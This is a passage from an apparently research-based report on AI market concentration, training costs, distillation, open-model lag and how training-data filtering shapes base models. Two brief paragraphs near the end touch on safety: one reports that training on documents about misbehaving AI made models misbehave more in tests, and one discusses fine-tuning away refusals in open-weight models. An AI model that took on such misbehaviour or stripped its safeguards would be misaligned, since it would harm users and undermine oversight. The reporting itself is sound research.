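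A year later, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition at the frontier as well. In September 2023, GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55% of comparisons, and OpenAI had cut its price for generating text by 92% in under 20 months. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

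A crowded market may still become concentrated. When rivals sell nearly identical products, they undercut each other until the price barely covers $c$, and nobody earns back $F$. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to that point. Companies can continue this way only while investors keep funding them. Inflection's fate is consistent with this pattern, as are the similar deals that Amazon made with the start-up Adept and Google made with Character.AI in 2024.

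A weak point of the theory is its assumption that $c$ is low. Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on serving customers in 2025, which would be an extraordinary share for a typical software company. The larger $c$ is relative to $F/Q$, the less a big company gains from its size. Fixed costs are still enormous, so scale is still an advantage, but probably a smaller one than in software.

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five leading developers in the table had probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The median estimates for these five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to come into use, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, and the five had 38% of them. With a six-month delay, their share would be 51%, so a share under half is likely but not certain. The rest went to smaller language model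 developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

A training run like GPT-6 Astra's needed 350,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of the total in operation. A newcomer with enough money could in principle have outbid other users for them, but it would mostly have had to rent them from the same few cloud companies as everyone else.

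Access to computing power may be narrowing. Hourly prices for chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Its simplest projection assumes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. They would then have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this projection naive because once the two companies were taking most of the supply, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips. For them to keep quadrupling their capacity, worldwide spending would have to more than double every year from a base of about $1 trillion.

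## Cheaper ways to get a base model

Matching today's best models costs billions of dollars, but matching the best model from a year or two ago costs far less. Methods and training text keep improving, so the same capability needs less computation each year. How far this weakens the claim that only a few organisations can make base models depends on how fast the required computation falls and whether newcomers can use the improvements.

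### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation $C$ to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs only

$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{C}{f(C)}$$

then $f(C)$ is the gain. It may differ between small runs and large ones.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most cited estimate, based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of $2^{12/8}$, or roughly threefold, a year. The 90% range for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, so the yearly gain could be between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

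Later estimates still disagree, and "several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold a year, by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, counting post-training and following only the most efficient models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also includes post-training, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

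Small developers may not get these savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more computation a small transformer needed when well-known innovations were removed. Even with estimates added from other papers, the measured innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while the figures of Ho and colleagues imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

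Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the earlier standard design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers (352-fold) and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computation between parameters and text (3.7-fold). Both help large runs more than small ones, so they conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more computing power.

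The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the result, in which developers found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs.

Even if the finding is right, it matters less to a newcomer than it seems. A run of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP costs about $21,000 at the rental price used earlier, so anyone with a few million dollars can train well past the scale at which both changes become worthwhile. Both changes are also public and older than GPT-4, so they can't explain why models have become cheaper since GPT-4.

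Better text probably explains much of that. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, all of which a newcomer can download. The newer text cut the computation needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. These runs used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, and the researchers think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

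Small developers can't download the data and methods that leading developers keep secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that this secrecy could slow their progress considerably, though they would still eventually reach any fixed level of capability as long as some progress is shared.

### What a 2023-level model would cost now

GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it has fallen by a factor of three each year since March 2023, matching it should now take a sixtieth of that, or $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and cost about $0.6 million.

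Epoch AI's data on real models provide a check. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists each model's estimated training computation beside it. The costs below again assume H100s at $2 an hour and 35% utilisation.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Capability score | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126 | $34 million |
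| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 124 | $1.6 million |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | $9.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 131 | $1.5 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147 | $0.8 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148 | $9.3 million |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so small differences between them mean little, but the differences in computation are much too large to dismiss. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 14 months later with a twentieth of the computation. Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot, matched Grok 4 six months later with about a ninetieth, though the estimate of Grok 4's computation is speculative.

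Some of the savings come from relying on existing models. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text that other models had written, and Phi-4's FLOP count leaves out the computation that went into those models.

A final run at GPT-4's level therefore costs $1.5 million or less. If research takes the same share of the computing budget as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, computing for the whole project would cost $6 million to $15 million, not counting staff.

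### Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American start-up, has published unusually full details of such a project. Arcee used to fine-tune other companies' models for business customers. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that 64 H100s had been enough for that work. In July 2025 the company released a first small model of its own, then spent six months working towards a large one.

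Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe pre-training on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips:

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.7 \times 10^{13}) = 1.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is four times GPT-3's computation and about one seven-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

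Another company, DatologyAI, assembled the text. It generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. The 17 trillion training tokens came from a mix of 20 trillion, which was about 40% synthetic if it included all the generated text. DatologyAI ran the generation on vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, so models that Arcee had not trained probably did the rewriting.

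Arcee saved on research by choosing a design from published work, which Atkins said took the team about two months. The team picked a newer optimiser, Muon, partly because Moonshot had already trained a good model with it, and did not run the comparisons that a more cautious laboratory would want. It tried the recipe on two smaller models first, but the first attempts at the large model still became unstable because the router kept overloading some experts. The team had to devise a new way of balancing the load across them.

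Arcee says the whole effort cost $20 million, including computing, salaries, data and storage for four models. Under the standard assumptions, Trinity Large's final run would account for only $2.1 million of that. The true figure is probably several times higher, because very sparse models use chips inefficiently. Trinity Mini, which has 3 billion active parameters, took about 45 days on up to 512 H200s, which implies a utilisation of about 10%. At that utilisation, Trinity Large's final run would have cost over $7 million on H100s.

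Arcee AI compares an early, lightly post-trained version with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from April 2025 with the same total number of parameters.

| Test | Trinity Large Preview | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 63.3 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 24.0 | 19.3 |

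Trinity and Maverick perform about equally well, though Trinity used only about 60% as much computation in training. Post-training then made a large difference. Atkins reported scores in the mid-eighties on AIME and 75 on GPQA for a version still undergoing reinforcement learning.

Arcee also released a checkpoint taken 10 trillion tokens into training, before the team had added any instruction data. Such checkpoints are rare, and they are useful to people who want to build on a base model with as few of its maker's later choices as possible.

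### Public and fully open models

Trinity's weights are open, but its training text isn't published. A fully open model also comes with its training text and code, so a builder can see what it was trained on. Public institutions and non-profits make most fully open models.

Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at the rental price. This is nearly five times the computation used to train Trinity, mainly because Apertus is a dense model.

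Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its makers also used distillation, so although anyone can read Olmo 3's training text, part of its ability may come from a model whose training text is not public.

K2, an older model from the LLM360 project, has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 65.5% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% but took about 50% more computation to train.

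### Training over the internet

A group without a data centre can pool chips in different places, but slow communication between them is an obstacle. In an ordinary cluster, chips exchange updates after every training step, over connections far faster than the internet.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run so far to get around this with open participation. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then shared only how the parameters had changed. From every block of 4,096 numbers, it sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried most of what it had left out into the next round. The saving is

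$$\frac{4096 \times 32\ \text{bits}}{64 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bits}} \approx 146$$

Anyone could join, so the organisers also needed protection against cheats. A validator program tested whether each participant's update lowered the loss on small samples of text. If the update helped more on random text than on the text the participant was supposed to use, the program gave it a negative score.

Lidin and colleagues tested the result alongside earlier internet runs and two models from ordinary clusters. Guessing on MMLU would score 25%.

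| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5 |
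| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did worse than both cluster models on four of the six other tests, and the models differ in data and recipe, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that training over the internet reduced quality only slightly. But Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 as much computation as GPT-6 Astra.

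In practice, participation wasn't open to everyone either. Each participant needed a server with at least eight B200 GPUs, which few individuals own. The organisers got fewer participants than they had planned for and had to extend the training schedule.

*Agora* (2026) describes a way to train a model on ordinary graphics cards by splitting it across many machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, but training used only $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3.

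People who contribute chips to a shared training run don't necessarily share control of the model. Covenant-72B's organisers chose the text, split it into pieces and assigned them to contributors, and the validator penalised anyone who trained on something else.

### Distillation

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to train it on the outputs of an existing one. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so they collect its answers to many prompts and train their own model on those. People now call both methods distillation.

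DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

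The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but less than half on the other two tests. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, probably less than ten, and calls the evidence patchy. The MATH results alone would suggest a reduction of a hundredfold or more.

Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax is the best-known evidence that followers use leaders' models this way. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, compared with the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. These are a competitor's allegations, but the amounts would be large enough to improve post-training noticeably.

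A distilled model depends on its source in several ways. The developer can't use a teacher that its owner keeps private or restricts to chosen customers. Copying answers gives the student little chance of overtaking the teacher, so the developer must distill again from each new generation of teacher or build its own reinforcement learning. The students in the table began as Alibaba's base models. DeepSeek added reasoning to them, but Alibaba's pre-training choices were already built in.

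### How far behind open models are

Models with open weights are the main alternative to paying a leading company for access, but they lag behind the best closed models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's score to exceed the closed one's, the lag was six months. The average gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier models improve by 14 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress.

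The newest figures cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The lag changes unevenly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes cycles in which a leading company makes an advance, such as reasoning, and the others then work out how to copy it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Benchmarks may overstate how capable such models are, since distillation tends to preserve what benchmarks measure better than it preserves broad knowledge. The comparisons also exclude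 the leaders' unreleased models.

A simple calculation shows how surprising the short lag is. If frontier computation grows by a factor $g$ a year and methods improve by a factor $a$, a developer with $1/k$ of the leader's computation and equally good methods is behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (a g)}$$

With $g = 5$ and $a = 3$, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computation lags them by ten months, and one with a hundredth lags by 20. With $a = 10$, the lags are 7 and 14 months. Open models lag by less than most of these figures. Distillation is one likely reason, and another is that the leaders' best models haven't always come from their largest training runs.

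The companies behind the best open models aren't small, though. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million a year on research computing. Arcee's $20 million is a better guide to what a small budget buys. Llama 4 Maverick scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, a level the frontier had passed in September 2024. If the first version of Arcee's Trinity Large was about as good as Maverick, it was some 16 months behind the frontier when it came out. The formula gives a lag of 18 months for $a = 10$ and 26 months for $a = 3$, taking Grok 4 as the largest training run of the time.

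A 16-month delay is tolerable for many uses. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. In return for the delay, Arcee got to choose its mix of training data and now owns a model that no supplier can withdraw. It still relied on DatologyAI for its training text, on Prime Intellect for chips and on its competitors' papers for much of the design.

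## How choices about training data shape a base model

Arcee's freedom to choose its own training text matters only if different text produces a noticeably different model. Claim 4 of the argument also depends on this, because others can't inherit a choice that has no effect on the base model. Most developers treat the details of their training data as trade secrets, so the best evidence comes from public datasets and from experiments that train the same model on different text.

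### From web page to training text

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, reduced 96 snapshots of Common Crawl to FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens, everything Common Crawl collected from 2013 to 2022, and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. They left out later years to avoid text written by language models.

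Website owners make the first choice, because they can use robots.txt to keep Common Crawl off their pages. Whoever builds the dataset makes the later choices. A saved page is full of menus and cookie notices, so a program has to extract the main text. Common Crawl supplies its own extracted text, but DataComp-LM reports that using a stricter extractor instead raised a small model's average score on 22 tests from 20.7 to at least 24.1, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The best quality filter gave a smaller gain at the same model size.

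Next, a classifier estimates the language of each page. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, while Google's older C4 dataset required a probability of 0.99. The table shows what happens to the text in the rest of FineWeb's pipeline and in the creation of FineWeb-Edu, a smaller educational selection.

| Step | Rule | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Basic filtering | Drop listed adult sites, pages that don't score as English, and repetitive or malformed text | 36 trillion |
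| Removal of duplicates | Keep one of each group of near-identical pages in a snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Drop pages with placeholder text, curly brackets, many short lines or little punctuation | 15 trillion |
| Educational filter (FineWeb-Edu only) | Keep pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for teaching value | 1.3 trillion |

Removing duplicates sounds like the most neutral step of all. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. If two pages have a fraction $s$ of their runs in common, each number matches with probability $s$. The program sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

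$$P(\text{duplicate}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

Two pages that are 50% similar have a 5% chance of counting as duplicates. The chance rises to 77% at 75% similarity and to nearly 99% at 85%.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the model. When they examined a snapshot from 2013, they found that a model trained on the 10% of its text they had kept performed worse than one trained on the 90% they had removed. The kept text also contained more adverts and lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the text found only in 2013 was mostly junk. The researchers then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot. As a result, FineWeb can contain dozens of copies of a page that stayed online for years, while a page that soon vanished may appear once.

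The simple rules have side effects too. C4 dropped every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. The rule gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on one benchmark but removed about 30% of the text, so Penedo and colleagues replaced it with three milder rules that together removed 22%. They kept C4's rule against curly brackets, which are common in computer code, so they advise users to add code from elsewhere.

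The educational filter relies on another company's model. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren, and a small classifier trained on those scores rated the rest. Models trained on the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, scored 37% on MMLU, up from 33%, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, up from 46%. The filter favoured pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment and travel. Anyone who trains on FineWeb-Edu depends on Llama's scores for the choice of pages, even if they never use Llama.

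DataComp-LM used a simpler classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words. It was trained on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages, and DataComp-LM kept the 10% of documents it ranked highest. The choice of good examples had a large effect on the scores. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 on the 22 tests when the good examples were a mix like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit). It scored 41.0 when they were instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

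People were poor judges of which text improves a model. Sixteen AI students and professors rated about 500 documents, and the filter that agreed with them best produced a worse model than several filters that agreed with them less. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that such classifiers work mainly by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't particularly resemble the good examples. The classifiers also respond to irrelevant features such as length. In practice, "high quality" means text that raises scores on the chosen benchmarks, and both teams chose English benchmarks made up largely of academic and common-sense questions.

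Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from technical forums raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of one trained on DataComp-LM's own filtered text from 31.1 to 29.9. The DataComp-LM team still added code and mathematics datasets for its largest run because it wanted a model that could do both. Synthetic text has since become another major part of training data, as in Trinity Large.

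### Whose writing the filters remove

When Google built the C4 dataset, it discarded any page containing a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the best-known study of what a filter removes, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset with and without this step. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the words, because a single listed word was enough to discard a document and longer documents were more likely to contain one.

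Researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual, and other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. In a sample of removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

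Dodge and colleagues classified documents by dialect, using a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. A model built from tweets can classify web pages only roughly, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

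Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 came from the web itself or from steps before the blocklist. African American English made up 0.07% of the final documents. If the blocklist removed 42% of such documents, their share without it would still have been only about 0.11%.

Bender and colleagues had complained that nobody knew what GPT-3's quality filter threw out. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description to find out. It is a logistic regression:

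$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Each $x_i$ reflects how often a word or short phrase appears, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ to separate reference texts like those OpenAI used from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to data about each school's area.

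Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school's average score was 6.9 percentage points lower in a fully rural county than in a fully urban one, and 1 point higher for each doubling of local home values. The predicted gap is about 11 points between a rural school where 20% of local adults have degrees and an urban school where 50% do and homes cost four times as much. But these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and all of the newspapers used the same website template.

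Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter measured resemblance to the reference texts, so it did not distinguish reliable from unreliable news sites, and a false story in the style of a newspaper passed easily.

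Both filters are now outdated. FineWeb screens out adult sites by web address instead of searching pages for words, and the DataComp-LM experiments suggest that a GPT-3-style filter is no longer competitive. But the newer filters also favor some kinds of text over others, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that quality filters still often exclude whole communities and topics.

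Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity on tweets in two dialects. Perplexity is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, or roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Between a model trained on FineWeb and one trained on FineWeb-Edu, perplexity rose from 247 to 575 for tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 for tweets in White-aligned English. The educational filter therefore made the model worse at both, adding 0.85 to the loss for the first group and 0.67 for the second. Most of the gap in loss between the groups was already present with FineWeb. Perplexity on scientific papers fell from 32 to 23, the kind of improvement the filter's makers wanted.

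### Training the same model on different text

Finding a pattern in a dataset doesn't prove that the pattern caused a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions about pairs of ethnic groups to a model whose training included C4, and found that "Jewish" was among the groups it associated most with positive descriptions and "Arab" among those it associated most with negative ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The overall gap is consistent with the model's associations, but Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link.

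In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested the effects of data choices directly by pre-training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of public datasets. They fine-tuned each model the same way on every test task, so systematic differences between the models could come only from pre-training. One classifier scored the text of C4 for quality, and another for toxicity, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups.

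| What they removed from C4 | Text kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic text, mild filter | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic text, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

Filtering low-quality text out of the training data improved the model's answers but made it produce more toxic text. When toxic text was filtered out, the model became less toxic but worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a content moderator on it. This is partly because toxic text isn't always low quality. Books, for example, scored high on quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources.

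Strict filters also leave less text, which may account for some of the losses. But having less text can't explain all of them, because removing the least toxic 8% improved the scores.

In another test, Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. Contrary to what the sources' names suggest, removing the general web crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. Removing books made the model less toxic but lowered its average score by 2.7%.

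The age of the training text affects how well a model performs. "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" compares models trained on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, testing them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the training text and the test text. The 2022 model did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years, so newer training text wasn't always better.

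Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the toxicity trade-off further. They suspected that a model which has seen little toxic text has no clear internal representation of it. Inside a model, a concept often corresponds to a direction $v_i$ in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

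$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A value near 1 means that two concepts share almost the same direction, so suppressing one also damages the other. In a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, adding 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Afterwards they tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction as the model writes. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

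| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
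| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering lowered its toxicity score to 2.6 but seriously damaged its predictions. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, because their losses are nearly equal. Their toxicity scores were 8.2 and 19.8, respectively. The benefit almost disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning. Steering also became less effective when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

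These models are tiny, so the experiment doesn't show that developers should add 4chan to a frontier model's training data. It does undermine the assumption that cleaner text always gives a cleaner product, because a developer who judged only the base model would have chosen the wrong dataset.

Dangerous knowledge may call for the opposite approach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pre-training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model can try to train away its refusals, but this is much less useful if the model never learned the subject. The two papers can both be right, because a model needs to recognise an insult to avoid it but doesn't need to know how to make a weapon to avoid explaining it. A filtered model will probably be less useful to scientists with good reasons to ask about the subject.

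Text about AI in the training data also affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Few developers would have thought to adjust the amount of science fiction or essays about AI risk in their training data, but leaving such text at its natural frequency is also a choice that affects the model.

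### Languages with little text

The choice of languages affects more people than blocklists do. In models from 2020 to 2023, the share of training text that was neither English nor code varied widely. According to Longpre and colleagues, it was 7% for GPT-3, 4% for Meta's first LLaMA, 22% for Google's PaLM and 71% for BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built to be multilingual.

The last term of the corrected scaling law, $2085/D^{0.366}$, gives a rough estimate of how much a language's small share of the training data raises the loss. With a trillion tokens, the term adds 0.08. With the 100 million available for Basque or Punjabi, it adds 2.5, and even endless repetition would only bring that down to 0.9. Speakers of these languages still get a worse model, but the true increase in loss is smaller than this estimate because a model also learns from related languages and from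 facts in English text. Nobody fitted the law to datasets this small, either.

The available text may also cover the wrong subjects. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) finds that Romanian web text contains much less science, mathematics and technology than English web text, and relatively more about finance and food. Filtering for educational value improved the results but left too little text to train a model from scratch, so the project depended on an American base model, Meta's Llama 2, which the researchers trained further. Developers working in languages other than English also have less research to guide them. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) notes that large-scale studies of model-based filtering for Arabic are still scarce.

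English speakers aren't equally represented either. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Indian and Nigerian sites use American data centres, so server location is a poor guide to where an author lives, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

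Synthetic text can add training data where people have written little. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a large synthetic collection in Indian languages. A fluency check rejected more than 10% of the Tamil and Bengali text, so the models that wrote it were weaker in some of the languages that are short of text. The effect on bias was mixed. In textbook-style Hindi text, a measure of religious bias fell from 1.43 in the source documents to 1.14 in the synthetic versions, but Hindi stories scored 1.58 for gender bias.

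*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch dataset that leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl, a general web crawl, in the hope of reducing bias and offensive content. It relies mainly on curated and moderated sources. Its makers acknowledge that the excluded text is rich in information about the world. Longpre and colleagues saw the largest drop in scores when they removed the general web crawl, so a model trained only on this corpus would probably answer questions less well.

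## Whether fine-tuning removes what the base model learned

The fourth claim of the dependence argument is true only if some of a base model's stereotypes and gaps survive both the developer's post-training and any later fine-tuning by a builder.

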